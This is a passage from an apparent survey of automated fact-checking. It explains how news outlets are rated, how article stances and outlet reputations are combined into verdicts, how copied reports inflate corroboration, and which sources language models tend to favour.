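Weighting articles by date lets a rating change as an outlet improves or declines, but it can also make the rating depend mostly on one article. The site act.tv had one article from 2025 and four from 2016 in the data. The 2025 article had a weight of 1 and the others 0.1 each, so it made up 71% of the total weight. Llama misjudged that article, and the site's rating rose from medium to high. Fox News, which MBFC rates low, was also rated high because its only article in the data was accurate and neutral. In the errors that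 Eldifrawi and colleagues analysed, every misrated outlet had fewer than eight articles.

With this approach, the system has to fact-check a sample of an outlet's articles before it can rate the outlet, which is some of the work that reputation ratings were supposed to avoid. But it can do this in advance and reuse the rating for every later claim.

### Asking a language model

The quickest method is to give a language model the outlet's name and ask for a rating. Mujahid, Azizov and colleagues (2025) tried this with several older models in *Profiling News Media for Factuality and Bias Using LLMs*. The best model matched MBFC's factuality grade for 56.5% of outlets, slightly below the 57.1% it would have matched by always answering "high".

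A much better method was to ask GPT-3.5 eighteen narrower questions about each outlet, such as where it stood on climate change or whether it was credible, and train a separate program on the answers. That program reached 80.6%. Twelve of the 18 questions concern the outlet's position on public figures, nationalities or political issues, so an outlet's politics may influence how accurate the program predicts it to be.

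GPT-5.5, a much newer model, also did poorly without training. When Eldifrawi and colleagues asked it to rate 60 outlets from what it already knew, its ratings matched MBFC's for 55.7% of them, compared with the 33% expected from guessing. Their own system reached 92% on the same outlets, but the comparison favours it because it had used other outlets to learn where MBFC draws the lines between low, medium and high. Half of the 60 outlets were also so new that GPT-5.5 may never have encountered them.

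Language models are better at rating news sites that are clearly reliable or unreliable than those in between. *Decoding AI Judgment* (Loru, Nudo and colleagues, 2025) tested three models from 2024 on the homepages of 2,302 news sites. The models recognised 85% to 97% of the sites that NewsGuard considers unreliable, but GPT-4o mini called 33% of the reliable ones unreliable. The models disagreed on sites that MBFC rates as medium credibility, and the share they called unreliable ranged from about half to 75%.

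### Political and regional bias

Loru and colleagues also found that, among sites NewsGuard considers reliable, all three models wrongly rejected right-leaning ones substantially more often than centrist or left-leaning ones. A fact-checking system using such ratings would give too little weight to a sound report from a conservative paper. Eldifrawi and colleagues cite a 2025 audit by Yang and Menczer in which nine language models also tended to rate left-leaning sites higher. The models' ratings correlated at 0.79 with one another but at only 0.50 with experts' ratings. Averaging several models would leave much of the error in place, because they tend to make the same mistakes.

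These studies measure bias relative to expert lists, so they cannot show whether the lists are fair. Ad Fontes tries to guard against political bias by having at least three analysts score each article, with left, right and centre all represented, according to *Public versus Less-Public News Engagement on Facebook* (2023).

Mujahid and colleagues' predictions were also less accurate for non-American outlets and for less popular ones, probably because GPT-3.5's training data contained less about them. They took nearly all their outlets from MBFC's English-language, mostly American selection, so the method remains largely untested on outlets in other languages.

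### An average is not an article

All these methods give each outlet a single number that covers everything it publishes. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that hardly any outlet publishes work of uniform quality, and note that poor sites often reprint sound reports from agencies such as the Associated Press. The sum would give such a reprint a low weight, even though it would give the original a high one.

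The medical dataset by Srba and colleagues gives a rough idea of how much outlets vary. Its figures count pairs of an article and a fact-checked claim that the article mentions. A pair is "true" if the article supports a true claim or denies a false one, and "false" if it does the opposite. An article that mentions three such claims therefore counts three times, and an article with a false pair may otherwise be accurate.

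| Outlets | Share of all pairs | True | False | Undetermined (approx.) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rated reliable | 25% | 20% | 17% | 63% |
| Rated unreliable | 69% | 17% | 22% | 61% |

Out of about 51,000 pairs, this comes to roughly 2,200 false pairs from reliable outlets and 6,000 true pairs from unreliable ones. Excluding undetermined pairs, 46% of pairs from reliable outlets are false, compared with 56% from unreliable outlets. On these figures, knowing an outlet's rating would help little in telling true pairs from false ones.

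The real difference is probably larger. Programs produced the labels for these pairs, and Srba and colleagues report that their stance program was right only 73% of the time on hand-labelled examples. Confusing support with denial turns a true pair into a false one, or a false pair into a true one, which makes the two groups look more alike. The program that matched claims to articles also made mistakes, such as linking the claim that omega-3 fatty acids lower triglycerides, a type of fat in the blood, to articles about other effects of omega-3. The figures are therefore good evidence that both kinds of outlet publish both true and false statements, but poor evidence of how often they publish each.

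An outlet's rating is therefore a poor substitute for a label on the article itself. Baly and colleagues accept outlet ratings as labels for training a program, where a large number of articles can make up for some wrong labels, but consider them a problem in testing. A program that had only learned to recognise outlets would score highly on a test labelled this way. Rating every article separately, as Ad Fontes does, avoids the problem but takes so much work that Lin and colleagues had its ratings for only 283 outlets.

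### Ratings by topic

Another option is to score an outlet separately on politics, health, sport and other topics. Schlichtkrull notes that MBFC's reports sometimes include warnings limited to one topic, for instance that an outlet is untrustworthy on health care or on news about one of its advertisers.

Scoring an outlet separately on each topic leaves fewer articles behind each score. If the outlet with 200 articles had spread them evenly over ten topics, each score would rest on 20. With 15 of the 20 on the right side, the confidence interval would run from 0.53 to 0.89, compared with 0.69 to 0.80 for the outlet as a whole. Topic scores therefore make sense for large outlets and broad subjects. For small outlets or narrow subjects, a topic score is mostly chance, although the outlet's overall average may not apply to the topic either.

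### Written background checks

Schlichtkrull proposes replacing the numerical score with a *media background check*, a short text about who owns an outlet, how it makes money, where it leans politically and which fact-checks it has failed. From one such text, readers learn that the site Natural News earns money from health supplements and has spread misinformation about vaccines, so they can see that it is especially doubtful on medicine. A score of 0.1 would not show this.

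A language model first drafts the check on an outlet from its training data. The system then runs seven fixed searches on matters such as funding and ownership, and a second program extracts an answer from each useful result. The language model adds these answers to the draft one at a time. In a test, 11 researchers rated the difficulty of deciding which of two conflicting sources to trust at 1.95 out of 5 with a check and 2.88 without one. They all worked on language technology, so the general public might benefit more or less than they did.

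The checks still leave out most of what a human reviewer would include. In *MEDIAREF*, Nichols, Schlichtkrull and Ousidhoum (2026) compared eight models' checks with MBFC's reports. Even with web documents, the best model reproduced only 29.9% of the facts tested. GPT-5 mini, the newest OpenAI model in the comparison, reproduced 27.8%, though it made fewer errors than most. The measure is somewhat harsh, since Schlichtkrull had found that MBFC's reports score only 84.1% when compared with themselves.

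Nichols and colleagues rated how informative the checks were on a scale from 0 to 3. Checks on local outlets did worst, with 71% scoring 1 or less. The check on *The Jackson Sun* contained little more than the remark that there was no public record of failed fact-checks, which may only mean that nobody has fact-checked the paper.

A background check also relies on sources that may themselves be unreliable. Schlichtkrull concedes that checking those sources would require another round of checks, and so on without end. The method can only help readers who already trust some sources to extend that trust to other sources.

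### Leaving an outlet unrated

When there is too little information to rate an outlet, the system can record it as unknown, which is safer than treating missing information as a good or bad sign. For example, Iffy lists only unreliable sites, and Lin and colleagues gave every site missing from it a 1, the top score. The site What Does It Mean was missing, so it has a 1 in the Iffy column of the earlier table, although MBFC gave it 0.11 and the fact-checkers gave it 0.

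In the audit that Eldifrawi and colleagues cite, larger language models tended to decline to rate lesser-known sites when they had little information about them, while smaller models were more likely to give a wrong rating. Declining reduces the number of sites a model rates but makes the remaining ratings more useful.

Leaving an unrated outlet's article out of the sum keeps an unknown site from changing the verdict, but it may also lose the only original reporting on the claim, as a search limited to rated sites may. The system can instead show the article to the user separately, with its stance and a note that the outlet has no rating.

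## Combining stance and reputation into a verdict

Suppose a search finds five articles about a claim, each from a different outlet. Two of the outlets deny the claim, and their records show that they take the right side 90% and 80% of the time. The other three support it, and each is right 60% of the time. The verdict depends on the combining rule:

| Rule | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Counting | 3 − 2 | +1, true |
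| Reputation-weighted sum | 3 × 0.6 − 0.9 − 0.8 | +0.1, barely true |
| Log-odds weighting | odds of (1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5) ÷ (9 × 4) = 0.094 | 9% chance of being true |

### Counting and the weighted sum

*Beyond Majority Voting* (2025), a paper on pooling the answers of several language models, proves that counting votes is the best possible rule when all sources are equally accurate. News outlets are far from equally accurate, and counting does badly on them. Popat and colleagues compared four rules day by day on the 439 claims whose date of origin they knew. Counting had the lowest macro-averaged accuracy and was the only rule that had not caught up after a month. The best rule used the articles' language and stance, their outlets' reputations, and whether support or denial was growing faster. It reached about 80% within four or five days.

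For these five outlets, the weighted sum always gives the same verdict as a simple majority vote, because any three of them have a combined weight of at least 1.8 and the remaining two have at most 1.7.

The weights are too similar because even an outlet that picked sides at random, whose articles would be worthless as evidence, gets a weight of 0.5. Subtracting 0.5 from every accuracy fixes this. The weights become 0.4, 0.3 and 0.1, and the total is 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4, so the method rates the claim false.

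Hwang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability*, rescale accuracy in a similar way. In their system, a language model answers a question separately from each source's documents, and a weighted vote combines the answers. Each weight is N × accuracy − 1, where N is the number of possible answers, so with two possible answers, a source that is right half the time gets zero. One test question was when a television series would return. Two sources with estimated accuracies of 0.26 and 0.32 gave November 2018, and one with 0.89 gave November 2017. A majority vote chose 2018, but the weighted vote correctly chose 2017.

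### Log-odds weights

The 9% in the table comes from comparing how often these five stances would occur together if the claim were true with how often they would if it were false. We can picture this with 100,000 true claims and 100,000 false ones.

- On a true claim, both denials are mistakes and all three supporting articles are right. The probability is 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, which gives 432 claims.
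- On a false claim, both denials are right and all three supporting articles are mistakes. The probability is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4, which gives 4,608 claims.

The pattern therefore turns up 5,040 times, and in 432 of those cases, or 8.6%, the claim is true.

The same calculation works with odds. An outlet that is right 90% of the time is right nine times for every mistake, so its denial divides the odds that the claim is true by 9. The 80% outlet divides them by 4, and each 60% outlet multiplies them by 1.5. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into a sum of the familiar kind:

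log-odds that the claim is true = sum over all articles of (stance × log(accuracy ÷ (1 − accuracy)))

| Outlet's accuracy | Weight in the plain sum | Log-odds weight |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.41 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 1.39 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 2.20 |
| 99% | 0.99 | 4.60 |

If reputations are simply added, two outlets with a reputation of 0.6 outweigh one with a reputation of 0.9. With log-odds weights, six 0.6 outlets are needed to outweigh the 0.9 outlet. Log-odds weights also keep unknown outlets from affecting the verdict, because their default reputation of 0.5 gives them a weight of zero.

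Berend and Kontorovich (2013), in *Consistency of weighted majority votes*, credit the rule to Nitzan and Paroush, who showed in 1982 that no other rule makes fewer mistakes when outlets err independently, true and false claims are equally common, and the outlets' accuracies are known. Under those conditions, log-odds weighting would give the right verdict on 90.6% of claims covered by these five outlets. Counting and the plain sum would be right on 84.7%, less often than the best outlet alone.

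### What the 9% depends on

A site can earn most of NewsGuard's points for good practice, so an expert's score isn't a measure of accuracy. Before using log-odds with expert ratings, a designer has to measure how often outlets at each rating are right.

The 9% also rests on the assumption that the claim was as likely to be true as false before anyone read the articles. Only 26.3% of claims in the Snopes set are true, and with that as the starting probability, the same five articles give a 3% chance that the claim is true. If nine out of ten claims of this kind were true, the chance would be 46%. Berend and Kontorovich regard this as a minor problem, since the share of true claims is easy to estimate from data. That holds for a fixed collection, but users of a public tool may submit a very different mix of claims from one month to the next.

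A single accuracy figure for each outlet also assumes that it errs equally often on true and false claims. Many outlets probably don't, because supporting articles are so much more common than denials. Suppose each of the three weaker outlets supports 90% of true claims and 70% of false ones. Each is still right 60% of the time on an even mix of true and false claims, but its support multiplies the odds by only 0.9 ÷ 0.7, or about 1.3, and the claim's chance of being true falls from 9% to 6%. A denial from the same outlet would be much stronger evidence, dividing the odds by 3. Keeping separate accuracy figures for true and false claims would account for this difference, but it would split each outlet's already short record.

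Short records also cause problems. An outlet that was right on all four of its past claims has an estimated accuracy of 100% and an infinite log-odds weight, so it would outweigh any number of others. If two such outlets disagreed, the sum would be undefined. The correction used for learned reputations, which adds two imaginary right articles and two wrong ones to every record, lowers the outlet's estimated accuracy to 75% and its weight to 1.10.

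Berend and Kontorovich also analyse a cruder weight, accuracy minus 0.5, for outlets with very short records. These weights are always finite, but they make poor use of an excellent source. If one outlet that is right 99% of the time denies a claim and three that are right 70% of the time support it, the cruder weights favour the three by 0.60 to 0.49, while log-odds weights favour the one by 4.60 to 2.54. The better choice depends on how sure the designer is that the 99% figure is accurate.

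### When the program misreads the stance

So far the example has taken the stances as given. If a program reads them correctly only 70% of the time, and otherwise mistakes support for denial or the reverse, there are two ways for an outlet's recorded stance to be right. Either the outlet was right and the program read it correctly, or the outlet was wrong and the program misread it:

effective accuracy = 0.7 × accuracy + 0.3 × (1 − accuracy)

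The 90% outlet then counts as only 66% accurate (0.63 + 0.03), the 80% outlet as 62% and the 60% outlets as 54%. These figures give the claim a 34% chance of being true. Without the correction, a system would still report 9%, which is far too confident. Even an outlet that never made a mistake would count as only 70% accurate, so at this level of error a better stance classifier would help more than a better list of outlets.

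The correction is meant for expert ratings. A reputation that a program has learned from predicted stances already reflects the program's reading errors, so applying the correction to it would discount the outlet twice for the same errors.

The 34% also depends on the reading errors being independent, and the articles about Tiger Woods showed that they often are not. If the program got every stance backwards for 30% of claims, no number of articles could bring the chance below 30%, because the claim in question might be one of those.

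### Nine articles, one report

Now suppose that nine outlets support the claim instead of three, each again with an accuracy of 60%, but all nine are repeating a single report. The same two outlets deny the claim. Treating the nine as independent sources multiplies the odds by 1.5 nine times, a factor of about 38, while the denials divide the odds by 36. The chance that the claim is true rises to 52%. If the report is counted once, it multiplies the odds by only 1.5, and the chance is 4%. The plain sum does even worse, giving +3.7, a confident "true".

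Copying on this scale is common in online news. In *The Production of Information in an Online World*, Cage, Herve and Viaud (2019) followed stories across French news sites and found that only 33% of the content was original. Other sites reproduced a quarter of the stories in under four minutes. A program that searches an hour after a story breaks may therefore find a page of results that all come from one piece of reporting.

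AI search assistants can make a claim look better corroborated than it is by citing pages that share a source. Zhao, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents*, examined 256 answers from Tencent's assistant Yuanbao that had passed a check for correctness. In 85 of them (33.2%), the assistant cited several web pages that traced back to too few independent origins. Language models also tend to treat repetition as consensus, according to research summarised in *How retriever redundancy and diversity impact RAG effectiveness* (2026).

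### Detecting copies from shared mistakes

Database researchers worked on this problem well before fact-checkers did. Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava (2015), in *Data Fusion*, give an example with five sources that list the employers of five researchers. The fourth source copies the third exactly, and the fifth copies it with some changes, so a poor source gets three votes. A majority vote among all five sources gets three of the researchers wrong. Without the two copiers, it gets four right and ties on the other.

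Shared errors are the clue that one source copied another. Two accurate sources will often agree without copying, but they are unlikely to make the same mistake independently. Suppose two sources are each right 60% of the time, and that a copier takes 80% of its entries from the other source. If a question has 100 possible wrong answers, giving the same wrong answer multiplies the odds of copying by about 200, while giving the same right answer multiplies them by only 1.5.

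Detecting copying from shared mistakes works much less well for stances. A claim that is either true or false has only one wrong answer, so in Dong and colleagues' formulas a shared mistake multiplies the odds of copying by only 2.2. To find copies among news articles, a program needs details that can go wrong in many ways, such as a misspelt name, an incorrect figure or an odd turn of phrase.

*Sailing the Information Ocean with Awareness of Currents* (2009) adds a clue for detecting sources that copy only some of their material. If a source is much more or much less accurate on the entries it shares with another source than on its other entries, it probably copied the shared ones.

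Once the program has estimated who copies whom, Dong and colleagues reduce each copier's vote to its "independent fraction". Copiers keep some weight because they may check some of what they take or add something of their own. If the program puts the chance that any two of the nine outlets in the example are dependent at 100%, and copiers take 80% of their material, the first outlet counts as 1, the second as 0.2, the third as 0.04, and so on. The total is 1.25 independent outlets, and the claim's chance of being true is again about 4%. If the program puts the chance of dependence at only 50% for each pair, the total is about 2.5 and the claim's chance of being true is 7%, so even an uncertain estimate of copying removes most of the error that copying causes.

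Dong and colleagues tested the method on author lists from 877 online bookstores, covering 1,263 computer science books. They checked the results for 100 of the books against the covers.

| What the rule takes into account | Correct author lists |
|---|---|
| Number of stores only | 71% |
| Accuracy of each store | 79% |
| Copying between stores | 83% |
| Accuracy and copying | 87% |

Here copying mattered more than accuracy, and being copied was not a sign of quality. A vote among only the ten most-copied stores produced correct results for just 58% of the lists. The result may not carry over to news in the same proportions, because booksellers copy whole catalogues, while a reporter may rewrite a story or add information from a phone call.

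The basic method considers only direct copying between two sources. Li and colleagues describe work on harder patterns, in which several sources copy from one original or a copy passes through a chain of sources. News agencies produce both patterns every day.

### Simpler remedies for news

A fact-checking system can group articles with nearly identical text and count each group as one vote. This catches reprints but misses rewritten stories, and a loose similarity threshold groups independent reports together. Two reporters who attended the same press conference will use several of the same long quotations, although each could have noticed something the other missed.

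Tracing the report to its origin works better when outlets rewrite the text. Articles often name the outlet they rely on, and publication times help when they don't. The group should then be weighted by the originator's reputation, not the copiers'. If the nine weak outlets in the example were reprinting an agency that is right 90% of the time, their single vote would multiply the odds by 9. The claim's chance of being true would then be 20%, compared with 4% if the original source were also weak.

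Language models can now do some of this tracing. Zhao and colleagues built 1,160 test cases in which a model grades an answer on a seven-step scale that covers citation, independence of sources and handling of disagreement. A small model with 4 billion parameters gave the right grade in 38% of cases before training and 84% after. A much larger model, GLM-5.3-Flash, was right in 87% without special training. The grade covers more than independence, and the researchers planted some of the documents, so these figures don't show how often a model would find the true origin of a story on the open web.

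Different origins don't guarantee independent evidence either. *GraphEcho* (2026) points out that separate document identifiers do not establish that two scientific studies are statistically independent, and two newspapers can likewise interview the same mistaken official. The paper's tests are still a useful model for checking a combining rule. They start with one piece of evidence on each side, then add either four more versions of the supporting piece or supporting evidence from four new origins. The verdict should shift only in the second case.

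Scoring sources by how well they agree with one another can still reward copying. Jiang, Feng and Mehta (2025), in *Incentive-Aligned Multi-Source LLM Summaries*, score a source by how often its stance matches another source's on the same claim, minus how often their stances match on different claims. A source that supports every claim gains nothing, because it matches its peers equally often in both cases. But a source that copies another matches it claim by claim and would score well. Jiang and colleagues rule this out in their proofs by assuming that sources' stances on a claim are independent once its truth is fixed.

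### Learning the weights from past verdicts

A designer can also train a classifier to learn the weights instead of calculating them. Nguyen and colleagues represent each claim as a list of stances, one for each outlet that covered it, coded +1, 0 or −1. A logistic regression learns how much each outlet's stance should count towards "true", "false" or "unknown", and these learned weights serve as the outlets' reputations. If there are only two verdicts and the outlets are independent, the learned weights should approach the log-odds weights.

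A trained classifier has two advantages over the formula. It can give an outlet a negative weight, so support from a site that is usually wrong counts against a claim, as Nakov thought it should. It can also adjust partly for copying, because it splits the weight between two outlets that always take the same side. But it needs many claims per outlet, and Nguyen and colleagues had only 180 Emergent claims for training.

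To get a single figure for each outlet, Nguyen and colleagues added the absolute values of its three weights. A site that was reliably wrong would score as high as one that was reliably right, so the figure is better understood as measuring an outlet's influence on the verdict rather than its trustworthiness.

*DeClarE* uses reputation at an earlier step. A neural network takes a 100-word passage from each article and a short list of numbers learned for the outlet, and scores the claim based on that article alone. The system then averages the scores with equal weight. The outlet's identity can therefore affect how the network interprets the text, but the average doesn't become more certain when more articles agree. Five articles that each score the claim at 70% still average 70%, whereas five independent reports of that strength would justify almost 99%.

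### Inferring everything together

All of these systems work in stages, and later stages don't correct mistakes made in earlier ones. The main model in Nguyen and colleagues' paper instead estimates the stance of each article, the reputation of each outlet, the verdict on each claim, and the reliability of the people who labelled the training data all at once.

For each labeller, the model keeps a table of how often that person gives each label when the true answer is support, denial or neutral. If a paid worker usually marks reported accusations as support where the journalist would choose neutral, as all the workers did with the ISIS headline, the model can learn that this worker's "support" may mean neutral.

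Training alternates between two steps:

1. Holding the reputations and the other parameters fixed, estimate the probable stance of every article and the probable verdict on every claim. The estimate for an article combines the wording of its headline, the labels people gave it, and how well each possible stance would fit the verdict.
2. Holding those estimates fixed, recalculate the reputations, the weights for words and the labellers' tables. Then return to step 1.

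In the model, stance and verdict affect each other. If a reputable outlet publishes an ambiguous headline about a claim that the journalists have judged false, the model is more likely to classify the headline as a denial. This can correct a misreading, but it can also make the evidence look more consistent than it was.

The exact estimates in step 1 would take too long to compute, so Nguyen and colleagues tried two approximations. Gibbs sampling, which draws many random combinations of stances and verdicts, took about an hour on Emergent. Variational inference, which replaces the full calculation with a simpler one, took about five minutes. They suggest giving users the quick answer first and refining it in the background.

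Both versions did better than two separately trained classifiers, one for stance and one for the verdict, and Gibbs sampling gave the better verdict probabilities. Nguyen and colleagues call the differences modest. With 60 test claims, they found verdict accuracy too noisy to report, so they used the Brier score, which measures how far the predicted probabilities are from the outcomes. The quick version also did consistently better than the separate classifiers on the Snopes claims.

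The model can also select the articles that would be most useful for people to label. In one experiment, Nguyen and colleagues had paid workers label articles during the check, favouring those from the most influential outlets about the claims with the most uncertain verdicts. The workers' labels tended to improve both the stances and the verdicts.

One example is the claim that IBM would cut more than 110,000 jobs in a week. The system found articles from nine outlets and rated the claim unlikely to be true because the credible outlets disagreed about it.

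### How much reputation adds

Popat and colleagues tested their system on the Snopes set with different kinds of information removed. For each article, a classifier estimated the probability that the claim was true. The system multiplied this probability by the outlet's reputation and added up the results across articles. It did the same for "false" and chose the verdict with the larger total. Without reputations, it averaged the articles' probabilities.

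| Information used | Macro-averaged accuracy |
|---|---|
| Stance | 68.97% |
| Language style | 69.07% |
| Language style and reputation | 71.34% |
| Stance and language style | 73.76% |
| Stance and reputation | 79.67% |
| Stance, reputation and language style | 82.00% |

Reputation adds nearly 11 points to stance but only about 2 to language style. This makes sense because reputation determines how much weight an article gets, but the system needs stance to decide whether the article counts for or against the claim. Adding language style to stance and reputation gains only another 2 points, so those two provide most of what the system needs.

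A more elaborate version that learned all the parts jointly raised overall accuracy from 81.39% to 84.02%, but macro-averaged accuracy fell to 80.00% because it judged more claims false. It recognised 88.74% of the false claims and 71.26% of the true ones.

The 11-point difference is good evidence that reputation helps on claims like those Snopes checks, but weaker evidence about reputation in general, because Popat and colleagues learned the reputations from other Snopes verdicts. They kept the test claims separate and gave outlets missing from the training claims a score of 0.5. But the same editors had chosen and judged both groups of claims, and the same stance classifier had classified the articles, so the scores could help with the next Snopes claim without measuring how trustworthy an outlet is. The experiment therefore can't show whether NewsGuard's ratings would help as much, or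 whether the learned scores would help with a disputed report about a budget.

In a second test, the system, trained on Snopes, correctly rejected 88 of the 100 Wikipedia hoaxes and 82% of the 57 fictitious people. This doesn't settle the matter, because all of those claims are false and a program that always answered "false" would have scored 100%.

The results for *DeClarE* suggest that reputation adds less when a system analyzes the articles more closely. Adding the learned numbers for outlets to the simplest version of the network raised the average of its accuracies on true and false claims by about 2 points, both on Snopes and on claims from PolitiFact. In a version that already focused on the words most relevant to the claim, the gain was 1.5 points on PolitiFact and almost nothing on Snopes. The full network scored lower than Popat and colleagues' older system on Snopes (78.6% against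 82.0%) but higher on PolitiFact (68.5% against 62.3%).

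## How language models use source and stance

A language-model fact-checker can work without a set formula for weighing good outlets against poor ones. The designer puts the claim and the retrieved passages into one prompt, and the model writes a verdict without stating a weight for any article. The model still favours some sources over others, but researchers have to run experiments to find out which ones and by how much.

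Some earlier systems used a language model only to judge stance. *VeraCT Scan* (Niu, Guan and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-4 Turbo to label each search result as supporting the claim, contradicting it or inconclusive. A small trained classifier then combined these labels with a five-level rating of each outlet. The system was right on 91.7% of about 1,200 claims from PolitiFact and Snopes, but Niu and colleagues report no results without the ratings, so it is unclear how much the ratings contributed.

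The system in *Contradiction to Consensus* (Biswas and Uzuner, 2026) does not weight evidence by source. It searches Wikipedia, the medical database PubMed and Google for both the claim and its negation, removes duplicate sentences, and gives the rest to a language model. On one collection of political claims, all five models tested did worse with this pooled evidence than with Google's results alone, by 9 to 12 percentage points. Medical abstracts contain little about politics, and nothing in the system reduced their influence. On another collection, pooling raised one model's accuracy by 13 points and left two others almost unchanged.

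### Claims on which the articles disagree

Source reputation matters most when articles disagree. *Resolving Conflicting Evidence in Automated Fact-Checking* (Ge, Wu and colleagues, 2025) introduces CONFACT, a dataset of such cases. The researchers started with 3,180 claims from two fact-checking datasets, all labelled clearly true or false. They used GPT-4 to turn each claim into a yes-or-no question and collected Google's first ten results for it. GPT-4 then classified each page's stance three times, once from the web address alone, once from the text, and once from the text after writing out its reasoning. Each page received the majority label.

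GPT-4 found at least one page in support and at least one against for 611 of the claims, or 19.2% of the total, although the paper reports 17.8%. Human annotators then checked pairs of opposing pages and agreed that there was a conflict for 287 claims. The true rate of conflict may therefore be closer to 9%, and GPT-4's stance errors may account for many of the other cases.

One example is the claim that the footballer Paul Pogba retired from the French national team over President Macron's comments on Islamist terrorism. Iran's Mehr News Agency supported the claim and the BBC denied it.

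The annotators also rated about 96% of mainstream news sources as reliable or neutral, while MBFC considers about 30% of them unreliable. More than a third of the ratings were "neutral", so the 96% doesn't mean that the annotators trusted nearly all of these outlets. Still, people who label outlets by general impression will probably miss many unreliable ones.

### Three places to add the source

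Ge and colleagues cut each page into passages of up to 256 words and gave the model the five most relevant ones. They tried adding source information at three points in this process:

- Filtering: discard every document from an outlet with a low reputation before choosing passages.
- Ranking: choose passages by relevance + β × reputation, with β set to 0.8. A graded version uses the reputation score as it is, and an all-or-nothing version turns scores below 0.3 into 0 and all others into 1.
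- Background: leave the choice of passages alone, but attach a written description of the outlet to each one and instruct the model to take it into account.

Ranking passages by both relevance and source reputation can replace a useful passage with a less useful one from a more reputable outlet. Suppose a passage's score is its relevance, from 0 to 1, plus 0.8 times the outlet's rating. A passage with relevance 0.9 from an outlet rated 0.2 scores 0.9 + 0.16 = 1.06. A passage with relevance 0.5 from an outlet rated 0.9 scores 0.5 + 0.72 = 1.22 and replaces the first, even if it barely mentions the claim.

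The table gives the accuracy of three small models from 2024 on the 611 claims, in percent. The source information comes from MBFC.

| Source information | How the model answers | Llama 3.1 | Qwen 2 | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Directly | 71.4 | 78.4 | 77.6 |
| None | Majority vote over the passages | 79.9 | 79.7 | 79.5 |
| None | Told to ignore misleading passages | 72.2 | 78.9 | 76.1 |
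| None | Reasons in writing first | 77.6 | 72.3 | 75.5 |
| Filtering | Directly | 71.5 | 78.4 | 77.7 |
| Ranking, graded | Directly | 67.8 | 75.6 | 75.1 |
| Ranking, all-or-nothing | Directly | 68.1 | 74.3 | 74.5 |
| Background | Directly | 73.2 | 79.2 | 79.9 |
| Background | Told to ignore misleading passages | 74.5 | 80.0 | 73.7 |
| Background | Reasons in writing first | 78.1 | 71.9 | 76.9 |
| Background | Judges each passage, then resolves conflicts | 76.8 | 67.9 | 66.6 |

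The high accuracy of majority voting is misleading here because 486 of the 611 claims are false, so always answering "no" would be right 79.5% of the time. The three majority votes got 488, 487 and 486 claims right, but their macro-F1 was about 46 out of 100 because they almost never recognised a true claim. Most of the other methods had lower accuracy but a macro-F1 between 63 and 74.

The fairest test of source information compares the same answering method with and without it. Attaching a background to each passage raised the accuracy of direct answers by 0.8 to 2.3 points, or 5 to 14 claims. Filtering changed almost nothing, and ranking lowered accuracy by 2.5 to 4.1 points. When the model reasoned first or was told to ignore misleading passages, the background helped some models and hurt others. Ge and colleagues report a 10-point gain in F1 for Llama, but when the answering method stays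 the same, its largest gain is about 3 points on the 611 claims and about 4 on the 287 that people confirmed.

These results slightly favour written backgrounds over a score. With a written background, the model can use an outlet's record together with the content of the passage, whereas filtering and ranking select passages before the model has processed any of them. Filtering can also remove a misleading article that is needed to interpret a reliable article's denial.

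On the 287 claims confirmed by people, increasing the number of passages from five to ten lowered Qwen's accuracy from 72.5% to 57.1% when it was given backgrounds and reasoned before answering. Its accuracy rose slightly when it answered directly. An irrelevant article in a prompt can distract the model from the other articles, whereas in a weighted sum it adds zero.

Ge and colleagues also gave 20 of the claims to four language-technology researchers, each of whom judged ten. The researchers were right 49.5% of the time without backgrounds, 50.3% with MBFC's and 48.5% when machine-written backgrounds filled the gaps in MBFC's. They often answered "unsure". With so few answers, the differences are too small to show whether backgrounds help people.

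### Putting the sum back

A designer can also have a language model supply the numbers and let ordinary code add them up. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *CoVer*, ask GPT-4o for the stance of each piece of evidence and four scores between 0 and 1: how directly it addresses the claim, how well names, dates and figures match, how reliable its source is, and how much factual information it contains. The weight of each item is the average of the four:

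weight = 0.25 × (directness + match + source reliability + information)

The program adds up the weights on each side and picks the side with the larger total, or "refuted" if the totals are equal. If the evidence appears to support the claim, GPT-4o checks whether the supporting passages establish it or only repeat a rumour.

Source reliability counts for a quarter of a passage's weight in this formula. If a passage scores 0.9 on the other three measures, its weight is 0.925 when the outlet's reliability is 1 and 0.70 when it is 0.1. Two such passages from the less reliable outlet would outweigh one from the more reliable outlet by 1.40 to 0.925, so the formula has the same weakness as the plain sum.

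Even so, the system did better on CONFACT than written backgrounds, with GPT-4o behind both:

| | CoVer: accuracy | CoVer: macro-averaged | Backgrounds: accuracy | Backgrounds: macro-averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 611 claims | 89.4% | 81.6% | 80.8% | 77.4% |
| 287 claims confirmed by people | 88.4% | 74.3% | 75.9% | 64.4% |

The sum accounts for only part of the improvement. Without that stage, macro-averaged accuracy fell to 76.4% on the larger set but rose slightly, to 75.4%, on the smaller one. On a third collection, taken from disputed posts on X, CoVer had higher accuracy than the background method (86.0% against 82.8%) but much lower macro-averaged accuracy (64.5% against 76.1%). CoVer treats every doubtful case as refuted, which helps when most claims are false but causes it to reject many true ones.

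### Which sources models favour

A model may respond to the name of a source even if its designer adds nothing to make it do so. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, measured this with invented facts, so that the models could not rely on what they already knew. They made 7,440 pairs of tables about fictional people, places and organisations. The two tables in a pair differed in a single detail, such as a person's nationality, and the model had to choose which version was correct. The sources were fictional government agencies, newspapers, private individuals and social media accounts.

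The measure is the change in the model's answer when the source names appear:

source preference = probability of answer A with the sources named − probability of answer A without them

If a model gives answer A a probability of 50% without sources and 70% when a government agency supports A and a social media account supports B, its preference for the agency is 20 percentage points. Each pair appeared in both orders to cancel out any tendency to choose the first table.

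All 13 open-weight models favoured information with a named source over information without one. Overall, they ranked governments first, newspapers second, and individuals and social media accounts last, and 11 of the 13 ranked both governments and newspapers above the other two. They also favoured newspapers with larger circulations and accounts with more followers. Popularity is a poor guide to accuracy, as The Onion's PageRank showed, so this preference for popular sources could mislead a fact-checker.

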